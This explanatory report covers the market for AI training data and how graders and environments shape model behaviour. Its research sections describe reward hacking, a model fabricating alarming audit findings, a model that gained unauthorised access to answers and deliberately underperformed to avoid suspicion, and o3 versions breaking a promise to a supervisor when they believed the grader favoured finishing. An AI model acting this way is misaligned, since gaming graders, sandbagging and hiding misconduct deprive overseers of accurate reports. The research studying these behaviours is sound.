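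AI judges can also reward the wrong behaviour. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, and then for correctly identifying a behaviour they had planted. Under these rewards, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better. Rosu and Wang also had to include models with no hidden bad behaviour, because otherwise the investigator raised too many false alarms.

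One remedy for cheating is to have software detect and penalise it during training, but Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that this can teach a model to cheat in ways the software misses. They instead direct what the model learns from detected cheating into a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. The method also removed some undetected cheating, but they tested it only on small models with simple detectors.

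### How builders check their graders

Builders say that they find most faults by watching models attempt the task. Before delivering a task, Mercor has the customer's model try it about ten times. Software and human reviewers then check that each score matches the quality of the work. Foody says that Mercor sometimes also checks the grader against preference ratings, the kind of data once used to train the reward model that the grader replaces. People choose which attempts they prefer, and Mercor compares their choices with the grader's scores.

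If the model never solves a task, the task may be impossible. One founder told Barber and Denain that a second person should then try it without seeing the answer. Others said that a grader needs many rounds of revision before it is hard to cheat.

Doing this for a few tasks is manageable, but Foody says that some laboratories might buy 50,000 a month. Barber and Denain's interviewees described quality control as the main obstacle to growth. Finding experts was easier than managing them, and builders worried that contractors were using language models to do the work. Mercor gives its experts an AI assistant, but Foody says that a model can't reliably write the criteria for its own mistakes. It might get half of them right, which would be too noisy for training. Mercor sells expert labour, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

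Builders also benefit if models become less likely to cheat. Barber and Denain write that models had become better at avoiding reward hacking over the previous year, although it remained a top concern. They give no measurements, and the published evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the testing organisation METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. Hu and colleagues write that cheating has become more sophisticated and varied as models have improved.

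A model can also hide its cheating. Højmark and colleagues cite a case that Anthropic reported, in which a version of Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Counting perfect scores would not have revealed this.

### Reward-seeking

Alex Meinke of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will score well and acts on it. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could fake its way past some tests but refrains because a grader would probably notice. The model behaves as intended, but because it expects to be caught rather than because it has learned to do what the user wants.

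A model that aims to satisfy its grader behaves identically to one that aims to do what the developer wants, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI told the two apart by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training and trained copies of each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts.

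In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. If both copies wrote code in the style they believed the grader preferred, the model was prioritising the grader's preferences over the leadership's. The researchers repeated this with other points of style, and with users and European law in place of the leadership.

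Later model versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, on average across 14 coding tests. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. Their preferences among users, leadership and the law changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to the documents' contents in general.

The researchers then switched from style to honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task.

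| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was therefore more honest than the other when it believed that honesty scored well, but far less honest when it believed the opposite. A developer who tested it only under the first condition would have badly misjudged its honesty. These were research versions without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that customers used.

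Training on cheating had a similar effect. A version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b trained to reward hack shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

The result may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a project from a course for AI safety researchers, applied the method to the open model Olmo 3 before and after its training with verifiable rewards and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have differed too much from o3's to produce it, but one course project is not enough to establish the reason.

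Researchers are also studying why reinforcement learning makes some traits more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, presents a general method for measuring which training pressures are responsible, with supporting experiments. One such pressure may be the variety of environments. In the simplified mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely.

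Suppose a laboratory divides a million training attempts evenly among its environments. With 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can earn reward in 100,000 attempts. With 10,000 environments, it can earn reward in only 100. The habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all million attempts in both cases, so it gains an advantage over the narrow tricks as the number of environments grows. An honest effort to do the task can also earn reward everywhere, provided that the graders reward it. Buying more varied environments without checking their graders could therefore make a model both more capable and more inclined to seek reward.

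## What spending and suppliers' fortunes show

Suppliers' accounts, funding rounds and contracts give some idea of what laboratories pay for data. Companies selling expert work and environments generally grew faster than those selling crowd ratings, as one would expect if buyers were moving to the newer kinds of data. However, distrust of particular suppliers caused some of the biggest swings in suppliers' fortunes.

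### Five suppliers' figures

Appen, an Australian annotation company, grew by organising large crowds of workers, as Scale AI did. Handshake, like Mercor, started in recruitment. In the table, "company-stated" means the company or its chief executive gave the figure. "Reported" figures come from journalists, analysts or leaked documents.

| Supplier | Date | Figure | Measure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
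| Appen | August 2020 | Over $4.3 billion | Valuation (stock market) | Reported |
| Appen | December 2025 | Under $130 million | Valuation (stock market) | Reported |
| Scale AI | Early 2024 | Nearly $14 billion | Valuation | Reported |
| Scale AI | 2024 | $870 million, or over $1.4 billion | Revenue | Reported (sources disagree) |
| Scale AI | June 2025 | Over $29 billion | Valuation | Reported |
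| Scale AI | 2025 | $2 billion | Revenue (forecast) | Reported |
| Surge AI | 2024 | Over $1 billion | Revenue | Reported |
| Surge AI | 2025 | $15 billion | Valuation (sought) | Reported |
| Surge AI | January 2026 | About $1 billion | Annualised rate | Reported |
| Mercor | February 2025 | $75 million | Annualised rate | Company-stated |
| Mercor | September 2025 | $500 million | Annualised rate | Company-stated |
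| Mercor | October 2025 | $10 billion | Valuation | Company-stated |
| Mercor | January–June 2026 | $614 million | Revenue (gross) | Reported |
| Mercor | June 2026 | Over $2 billion | Annualised rate | Company-stated |
| Mercor | November 2026 | $20 billion | Valuation | Company-stated |
| Handshake | November 2025 | Over $150 million | Annualised rate | Reported |
| Handshake | January 2026 | $550 million | Annualised rate (gross) | Reported |
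| Handshake | Later in 2026 | Nearly $1 billion | Annualised rate (gross) | Reported |

Most of the figures up to 2025 come from *Feeding the machine*. Mercor's first figure is from *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate*, and Scale's June 2025 valuation is from *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. For 2026, Mercor's revenue figure comes from financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, and its annualised rate from Riley's *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (2026). Handshake's 2026 figures are from another report by The Information.

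An annualised rate is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so at a fast-growing company it is well above actual revenue. Mercor's $2 billion rate implies revenue of about $167 million for June 2026, but the company averaged about $102 million a month over the first half of the year. Revenue in that half was 70% higher than in all of 2025, so 2025 revenue was only about $360 million, even though the annualised rate had reached $500 million by that September.

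Gross revenue includes the money a supplier passes on to its contractors. Mercor's contractors receive 60 to 70% of what customers pay, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. So most of the money still pays for people's time, even though Mercor now sells environments too. Gross revenue is the right measure of what laboratories spend, but it makes Mercor look larger relative to companies that count only what they keep.

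Other figures are also uncertain. Kourabi and Patel put Scale's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion, while other reports put it at $870 million. Surge, at just over $1 billion, had already overtaken Scale only if the lower figure is right. Handshake's rate more than tripled between November 2025 and January 2026, so quickly that the two figures may not measure the same thing.

Surge's revenue appears to have barely changed between 2024 and January 2026, while Mercor's annualised revenue grew almost sevenfold between February and September 2025. That fits a shift of spending towards experts. But Surge sells expert work and environments as well as ratings, and its accounts are private.

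Appen's collapse is limited evidence of a move away from chatbot ratings. Its market value peaked more than two years before ChatGPT came out, so that move cannot explain the whole 97% fall. Appen also got 80% of its revenue from five large technology companies, and losing even one could have threatened the company.

### Changes in data and losses of trust

In early 2024, Scale asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers, although it already had access to hundreds of thousands of workers. Its customers wanted to teach chatbots to code, and the existing workforce evidently could not supply enough programmers. The request is good evidence that buyers wanted different workers, but weaker evidence that they wanted a different form of data, because programmers can either rate answers or write solutions and tests.

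In June 2025 Meta hired Scale's chief executive and took a 49% stake in the company, worth about $14 billion at the reported valuation. Rival laboratories did not want Meta to see their orders for training data, which reveal what a developer is trying to teach its next model. Kourabi and Patel report that several of these laboratories mostly stopped using Scale. Demand tripled overnight at Handshake and also surged at two other suppliers, Turing and Labelbox.

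Those customers left Scale because of who owned it, so part of Handshake's growth after June 2025 came from distrust rather than a new preference for experts. But that preference already existed. Handshake's chief executive, Garrett Lord, says established data suppliers came to Handshake looking for experts in 2024, and Kourabi and Patel think business was already moving from Scale to Surge.

Some customers also returned to Scale, or never entirely left. In September 2025 its interim chief executive said it was still working with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. *Feeding the machine* reports Scale's statement that its data business had grown every month since Meta's investment. But Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that Scale served the laboratories less than before. Both accounts could be true if the growth started from a much lower level.

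xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offers a clearer case of changing needs because it had recruited its own annotators, known as AI tutors, from the start. In September 2025 it cut general annotators in favour of specialists, with no ownership dispute at an outside supplier to explain the decision. Sacra's *From Scale to Specialist Infrastructure* argues that such a team can shrink quickly once models and software automate the easy work, leaving a smaller group of better-paid experts. This is an analyst's interpretation, and xAI may also have wanted to save money.

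Also in September 2025, Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Of the spending evidence, this relates most directly to the kind of data, but it doesn't show that Anthropic spent the money, and the sum is hard to reconcile with the contracts that suppliers describe. Barber and Denain heard that contracts were often worth six or seven figures a quarter. Even a dozen contracts at $10 million a quarter would total only $480 million a year. To spend $1 billion, Anthropic would have needed many more suppliers, much larger contracts or substantial work by its own staff. Kourabi and Patel believe it was working with more than a dozen environment companies, partly to make them compete on price.

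### How much laboratories spend

Investors and insiders put total 2025 spending on data above $10 billion and said that about five companies accounted for the vast majority, which would be close to $2 billion each. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) cites a TIME estimate of half that, roughly $1 billion a year for each major laboratory.

Adding up suppliers' revenue gives a lower total than the $10 billion estimate. For 2025, Scale's forecast of $2 billion, about $1 billion for Surge, $360 million for Mercor and at most $150 million for Handshake come to about $3.5 billion. Scale's figure also includes software and government work. Smaller suppliers and the laboratories' own annotators would have to account for nearly two-thirds of the $10 billion. That is possible, since there are dozens of other suppliers, but the estimate could also be too high.

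In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and the University of Illinois computer scientist Daniel Kang compared the combined estimated 2024 revenues of major labelling companies, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, with the estimated computing cost of training leading models released that year: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Grok 2, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large. By these estimates, labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as computing.

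The two sides of that comparison cover very different things. The suppliers' revenue includes a full year of purchases by every customer, for both released models and abandoned experiments. The computing figure includes only the final training runs, as Zhu and Kang acknowledge, so it leaves out earlier research and the cost of building data centres.

A wider measure of computing reverses the result, because human data can cost more than the final training run and still be a small part of a laboratory's budget. At a ratio of 3.1, the reported 2024 revenues of Scale and Surge alone, about $1.9 billion, would imply about $600 million of computing. Barber and Denain write that the $19 billion projected for OpenAI's research computing in 2026 is roughly double the 2025 figure, which implies that OpenAI alone spent about $9.5 billion on it in 2025. That is nearly as much as the insiders' estimate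 for the whole industry's spending on data.

Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. The 88-fold figure can hardly describe growth in total spending on labelling, because the 2024 total of $1.9 billion would then imply only about $21 million in 2023, when Scale was already a large company. They say Mercor, which was growing from almost nothing, largely drove the figure. It may be an average of individual companies' growth rates, in which a small start-up counts as much as Scale.

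The two case studies depend on an assumed price of $100 per example. The reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, an open Chinese model, cost about $500,000 in computing and used about 140,000 examples. Those examples would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, the 600 examples would have cost $60,000, compared with $360 for computing.

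Zhu and Kang note that data would still cost more even if the price they assumed were ten times too high. But the examples didn't necessarily require new human work. Existing problems, like those DeepSeek used for R1, cost far less than 140,000 new ones. The case studies therefore estimate the cost of having people make the data from scratch, rather than what the developers paid.

Kang has also suggested that laboratories talk more about data centres than about data because having to buy new data for each kind of work is hard to reconcile with telling investors that a model will soon be able to do almost anything.

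### Whether low-paid work is over

Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, argue in *Sweatshop data is over* that models learned the basics from cheap labelling but cannot learn from it how to run a large software project. To teach models that skill, they want full-time specialists who spend months building environments. They use "sweatshop data" to mean narrow, repetitive work that low-skilled people do in bulk, often for a few dollars an hour.

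They consider even highly skilled contractors inadequate if the contractors work only occasionally, without sustained knowledge of a project. Buyers have not fully accepted this view. Mercor's revenue has grown several times over since the essay appeared, and most of it goes to contractors. Mechanize also sells the kind of environment the essay recommends.

Less than three weeks later, TIME published a reply, *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?* (Perrigo, 2025), which agrees that the big money has moved to expert data but finds no sign that low-paid work has disappeared. Milagros Miceli, who studies data workers at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, told Perrigo that their numbers were not falling, "quite the opposite." Many were now checking that existing AI systems worked as intended, often after earlier jobs labelling data or moderating social media.

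Miceli's evidence comes from observation rather than a count of workers. Some of Perrigo's examples, such as removing harmful posts for Meta and TikTok, don't involve training chatbots. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* gives better evidence on the old kind of data. It describes a worker in India comparing pairs of answers on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale. It also cites a 2022 study in which workers in poorer countries spent 22.7 hours a week on a platform, 7.8 of them unpaid. At a nominal $3 an hour, they would actually earn about $2 an hour.

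Both sides can be right because low-paid work can be a small share of spending but a large share of hours. Suppose a laboratory spends $90 million on experts at $85 an hour and $10 million on raters at $2 an hour, ignoring suppliers' margins. The experts would work about 1.1 million hours and the raters 5 million. The raters would account for a tenth of the spending and more than four-fifths of the hours.

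The same distinction applies to Edwin Chen's view that new kinds of data complement older ones. *Feeding the machine* quotes him as saying that demand was "always increasing", but none of the figures above breaks down a supplier's revenue by kind of data. If a laboratory doubled its budget but spent the same amount on ratings, their share could fall from half the budget to a quarter.

A laboratory can also keep using a kind of data but have machines produce it instead of people, as DeepSeek did with the machine-judged comparisons used for DeepSeek-R1. Suppliers' revenue cannot show how often other laboratories have done the same.

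### The market in 2026

In March 2026, attackers stole data from Mercor, four terabytes of it according to 虎嗅网. Meta suspended its work with the company and had not resumed it by July, according to a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). OpenAI and Anthropic remained customers. Mercor's annualised revenue still doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in about four months, so the loss of Meta's business is some evidence of reduced trust in Mercor but very little evidence of weaker demand for experts.

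In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, a New York company that builds environments. Deeptune had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for models to practise in. The purchase suggests that Mercor, known for recruiting experts, now needed to sell software as well. But *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) notes that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, had personally invested in Deeptune, which raises a possible conflict of interest and makes the deal weaker evidence of demand.

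In November, Mercor announced $750 million of funding at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of a year earlier. Part of the money bought shares from employees, and the company hasn't disclosed how much was left for the business. Foody (2026) says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the funding will pay for more environments and for work with companies that want to train models on their own tasks. Mercor has good reason to look for other customers, because makers of general-purpose AI models provided about 91% of its revenue in the first half of the year.

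Some of those new customers may be in China. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to have an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win business from Chinese developers. According to Куликова's Russian news report, *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, the founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale, have criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Foody denies helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge also sells to Chinese laboratories.

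China is developing its own suppliers, about six months to a year behind the United States. In September, UniPat, less than a year old, was reportedly discussing an investment of about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. The article on 虎嗅网 describes the same change in demand in China, from labels to tasks, environments and the programs that check results. It also reports that developers have begun to calculate what the data they buy is worth by training models with and without it, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess.

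Laboratories are also doing more of the work themselves. OpenAI is building its own human data team and runs Feather, an internal platform for contractors. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing", which keeps a laboratory's training priorities secret and avoids suppliers' margins. If a supplier keeps a third of what it charges, a laboratory that hires the same experts directly could buy up to 50% more of their time for the same money, not counting the cost of recruiting and managing them. Suppliers' revenue could therefore fall even as laboratories use more expert work.

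## Why each kind of data loses value as models improve

Suppliers keep changing what they sell because better models make the existing data less valuable, for three reasons. A model can master the tasks, so that all its attempts score alike. It can surpass the people or software judging it, so that a higher score no longer means better work. It can also learn to produce the data itself, so that developers have less reason to pay people for it, even though the data is still good for training.

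Most kinds of data suffer from more than one of these:

| Kind of data | Model masters the tasks | Model surpasses its judges | Model can produce the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Yes, once its own answers are as good | No judge, but it can surpass the writers | Yes, by keeping its best attempts |
| Preference ratings | Partly, as replies become too similar to rank | Yes, when raters miss errors | Yes, for many everyday requests |
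| Expert data | Yes, as failures become rare | In some fields | Partly |
| Checkable problems | Yes | Rarely, mostly where the key is wrong | Yes, if software can check the answers |
| Rubrics | Yes, when every attempt meets every criterion | Yes, when the judge gives credit too easily | Partly, and best from an expert's answer |
| Environments | The tasks wear out, but the software lasts | Sometimes, when a grader overlooks poor work | Increasingly, for code and common apps |

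### When every attempt gets the same score

GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so a group of attempts is useful only if it contains at least one success and one failure. Suppose a model succeeds with probability *p* on each of *G* independent attempts. All of them succeed with probability *p*^*G* and all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*G*, so the chance of a useful group is

1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*

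| Pass rate | Useful groups, 8 attempts | Useful groups, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 70% | 94% | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 8% | 47% |

With groups of eight, a laboratory would need on average about 54 attempts to get one useful group from a task with a 2% pass rate, about 104 at a 99% pass rate, and just over eight at 50%. Larger groups are useful more often, but each one takes more computing power.

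These figures help explain the admission rules that builders described to Barber and Denain: a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The two versions differ slightly. A builder who stopped after 64 attempts without a success would reject, on average, 27% of tasks with a true pass rate of 2%. With 128 attempts, the share falls to 8%.

One interviewee would retire a task at a pass rate of around 70%, even though, by this calculation, 94% of groups of eight attempts are still useful at that rate. A likely reason is that the model can gain at most another 30 percentage points on that task and has more to learn from others. Only one person gave the figure, and other laboratories may keep their tasks longer.

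A task that the model never solves may become useful later. One person suggested to Barber and Denain that a developer should start with a mixture of tasks that the model solves 0%, 5% and 30% of the time, because training on the easier ones can help it solve the hardest. This works only if the tasks require some of the same skills. A model that learns to read error messages while fixing simple bugs can use that skill on a harder bug, but training on unrelated puzzles would help it little.

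A task can also stop being useful to one laboratory while remaining valuable to another. If the leading model solves it 99% of the time and a competitor's model solves it 30% of the time, the competitor can still use it for reinforcement learning. The competitor could also train its model to imitate a single good solution, which doesn't require failed attempts for comparison. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories behind the leaders tend to be more interested in imitation, partly because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run.

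### When people can no longer judge the work

Raters who miss bugs that ChatGPT can find are no longer much use for judging its code. Two tests from 2026 show that, in AI research, models have also surpassed experts at some kinds of judgement but not others.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments. On each of eight open-ended problems, the model chose what to try next and a separate coding agent carried it out, to keep programming skill from affecting the comparison. At least two human experts attempted each problem, and the best of their attempts became the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, at about a thirtieth of their average cost per run. The margin is uncertain because there were only eight problems, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

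Models did worse when they had to judge research that nobody had yet carried out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The answer key came from experienced researchers, who discussed their disagreements before giving final scores. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the key on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. The 17-point gap between the model and the researchers is more than three times the standard error of the model's score, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

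*TasteVal* scores models against the results of experiments, so a model can outscore every expert. *TASTE* scores them against researchers' preferences, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. Training on expert preferences has the same limit. The ratings remain useful while the experts judge better than the model, but the scores alone cannot show when that stops being true.

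An automatic check doesn't lose accuracy as the model improves, but it can be too coarse. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass a programming task's tests, although some are better designed than others. Once a model always passes, its solutions differ only in ways the tests don't measure, and a laboratory may need experienced programmers to judge them.

### Ratings from a model instead of a person

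Developers began replacing human ratings with a model's ratings soon after ChatGPT came out. In December 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, a method for making a chatbot less harmful. The chatbot answered provocative prompts, criticised its answers using a short list of written principles, and rewrote them. The researchers trained it to imitate the rewritten answers. It then produced pairs of answers to new prompts, and a language model chose the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on those choices.

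The method replaced tens of thousands of human judgements about harm with a page of principles. People still wrote those principles and many of the prompts, and they made all the comparisons of helpfulness.

Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google tested the substitution more directly in *RLAIF* (2023), using the Reddit summarisation task from OpenAI's 2020 experiment. They trained one model on human comparisons and another on comparisons made by a language model. People preferred each model's summaries to those of a model trained only by imitation about 70% of the time, and showed no preference between the two when comparing them directly. Summarising a Reddit post is well within a language model's ability, so the result is weaker evidence about comparisons that require a doctor. Machine-made ratings also pass on the rating model's biases, just as human ratings pass on the raters' biases.

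### Tasks and environments written by models

A model that writes its own problems can make them harder as it improves. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one model both invent and solve programming puzzles. To solve a puzzle, the model had to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write the program itself. Python ran the code to check each answer.

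The model got no reward for inventing a puzzle that it always or never solved. For any other puzzle, the reward was 1 minus the model's pass rate, so it was 0.875 for a puzzle solved once in eight attempts and 0.125 for one solved seven times. This rule automates the builders' practice of adding tasks that are hard but possible and removing easy ones. People chose the three types of puzzle and the scoring rule but wrote none of the training puzzles or answers. The model started with what it had learned from human text and code.

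Newer systems apply the same idea to whole environments. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) starts with command-line tasks that each have working tests. It can make a task harder, easier or different, depending on what the current model can do. If a task is too hard for the model, the system writes a simpler one as a step towards it. In the main comparison, *Envs-FORGE* and three other methods each used between 2.27 and 2.88 million tokens to produce 100 working environments.

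Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price, an environment would cost at most about $1.15, compared with $200 to $2,000 for a typical task from a supplier. But the comparison leaves out the cost of the original tasks, and a short command-line exercise is much simpler than a week of legal work.

Models can also build copies of everyday apps. In *MintAct* (2026), a coding agent creates small apps and tasks for each skill the model being trained needs to learn, and revises them until the tasks are solvable. The apps need so little computing power that thousands can run on the machines used for training. A stronger model provides demonstrations, and an AI judge then scores the attempts of the model being trained. This is a good way to teach a weaker model, but a laboratory that already has the strongest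 model has no stronger one to provide the demonstrations.

People had a larger role in *Fara-1.5* (2026), which used six simulated applications, including email, a calendar and an online marketplace. People recorded how they used the kinds of software being simulated, helped build and check the simulations, and wrote example tasks. A language model then explored each simulation and its database and proposed more tasks in the same style. The researchers found that the variety of environments mattered more than the amount of data.

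Other systems reuse work that people did for another purpose. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes projects that turn programming competitions and biomedical datasets into environments. In one called CLI-Gym, agents break working computer systems to create repair tasks. *Agent World Model* (2026) relies less on existing tasks. According to the review *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), it combines tools, stored program states and the dependencies between them into worlds where a model can practise using tools.

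All these systems need some way to check the work, usually a program or an AI judge, so models can most easily replace human task writers in fields where results are already easy to check. In law or medicine, a model can write many cases, but someone still has to know what a good answer would be.

### Learning from people who use the product

AI developers may get new training data from their own customers. When a programmer asks an AI coding tool for a change, the request is a real task and the programmer's code is its starting state. Accepting the change serves as a rating, and correcting it produces a demonstration. Because customers use the current model, the data stays up to date without the new rounds of ratings that Meta had to buy for Llama 2.

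Barber and Denain say that Cursor, which makes such a tool, can use its users' data to build training tasks. According to *Feeding the machine*, Cursor has pointed out that its users produce the kind of data laboratories pay for, and OpenAI and xAI were reportedly interested in buying it. Mercor's customer support team does something similar on a smaller scale. When its AI agent can't handle a request, employees answer the request and update the agent's rubrics so the agent can handle the next one.

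Ordinary use can't completely replace purchased tasks. A customer usually sees one answer, whereas GRPO needs several attempts from the same starting point, so the developer would have to save a copy of the customer's files and replay the request. Many customers would object, especially if the files were confidential. People also stop asking for things a model does badly, so the data may be scarcest where the model most needs to improve. Users' approval can also be a poor guide to quality, as OpenAI found when it trained GPT-4o on their clicks.

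If developers overcame these problems, suppliers could lose business even though models still depended on human work. The developers' customers would do that work as part of their own jobs, without pay from the developers.

### Two predictions about demand

AI laboratories expect to build models with general ability. Such a model, having learned mathematics and accounting, should be able to prepare a tax return without separate training on tax law and tax software. Daniel Kang told *Feeding the machine* that if the laboratories are right, the need for human data will fall as performance rises, until people are no longer involved.

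Kang, by contrast, thinks high-quality human data in each field will be the main bottleneck for AI progress, and that companies will have to buy new data whenever they want to automate a task or change how they do it. Mercor's Brendan Foody likewise says that reinforcement learning has a "limited generalization radius", so labs need separate tests for everything they want a model to do well.

Both sides have financial interests. General ability would help justify the money investors have put into the laboratories, while Foody's company sells the data that laboratories would need if models lacked that ability. Ryan Wexler of the investment firm SignalFire also doubts that general models will do everything, and SignalFire has invested in Centaur AI, which sells medical and scientific data. Kang, an academic, has a less obvious financial stake, although he argues the same case in his own research.

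Centaur's work for the mattress company Eight Sleep shows how specific the demand can be. Existing models struggled to detect snoring, so Centaur had more than 50,000 people label recordings of it. The example supports Wexler's view that individual companies will keep needing data of their own, though it doesn't show that a leading laboratory needs separate data for every office job.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to the US government's list of 923 occupations. Only 208 of those occupations had a task with at least five test questions, and Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Mercor acknowledges that including more benchmarks would raise coverage. The map also shows only where tests exist, so it doesn't show whether a model would do well in an untested occupation because of general ability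 or badly because it lacks the training data.

Buying data for every kind of work would be expensive but feasible. The government's list contains 18,797 work tasks. If each required 100 training tasks at $1,000 each, the full set would cost about $1.9 billion, less than a fifth of what insiders thought laboratories would spend on data in 2025. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether laboratories need to buy this data, and how often they would have to buy more as models mastered the tasks.

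### Does training in one field help in another?

Experiments on small models mostly support Foody and Kang. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which Kang co-wrote, compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the fields the models had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in other fields.

Since those models differed in many ways, the researchers also trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each. One copy was trained on mathematics, one on programming, and one on questions that depend on knowledge, such as legal and medical ones. Training on mathematics improved programming and vice versa, but neither improved performance on the knowledge questions. The copy trained on knowledge questions improved at mathematics and programming, but not reliably across other knowledge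 fields. If larger models behave the same way, a laboratory can't assume that paying doctors for data will improve its model's legal work.

Generating tasks automatically doesn't remove this limit. Hu and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter *Absolute Zero* model gained 30.12 points in programming but lost 23.31 points elsewhere. Its developers had reported improvements in mathematics too. The findings may be compatible, because Hu and colleagues' average gives more weight to tests with more questions, so losses on large knowledge tests could outweigh gains on small mathematics exams.

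But most of the models in the study had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and they were trained in only one or two fields. A large model trained in hundreds of fields might transfer what it learns much better. DeepSeek's experiment with V3.2 suggests this, since only training on varied tasks carried over to outside tests. If each new field makes the next one easier to learn, a lab could need a great deal of data now and much less later.

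### Why overall gains don't settle the question

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and product designs. Human reviewers judge whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026) reports that the record was 4.17% before Claude Fable 5 raised it to 16.1% in July 2026. In November, Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

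That is a very large improvement in work that a simple automatic check can't grade. It might reflect general ability, because suppliers in 2025 named software, finance and consulting as the fields most in demand, not animation or jewellery design. But laboratories could have bought thousands of design tasks since then, perhaps because the index had revealed a weakness. Laboratories don't disclose enough about their data to show which happened.

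Suppose a model's average score across ten fields rises from 10% to 40%. The laboratory might have bought data in all ten fields, with no transfer between them, or in only two, with the new skills carrying over to the other eight. The average would be the same in both cases, although the first required data from five times as many fields.

Results on tasks that require judgement are similarly ambiguous. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's tests of how long a task models can complete to include longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and models fell short of people at scoring philosophical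 arguments.

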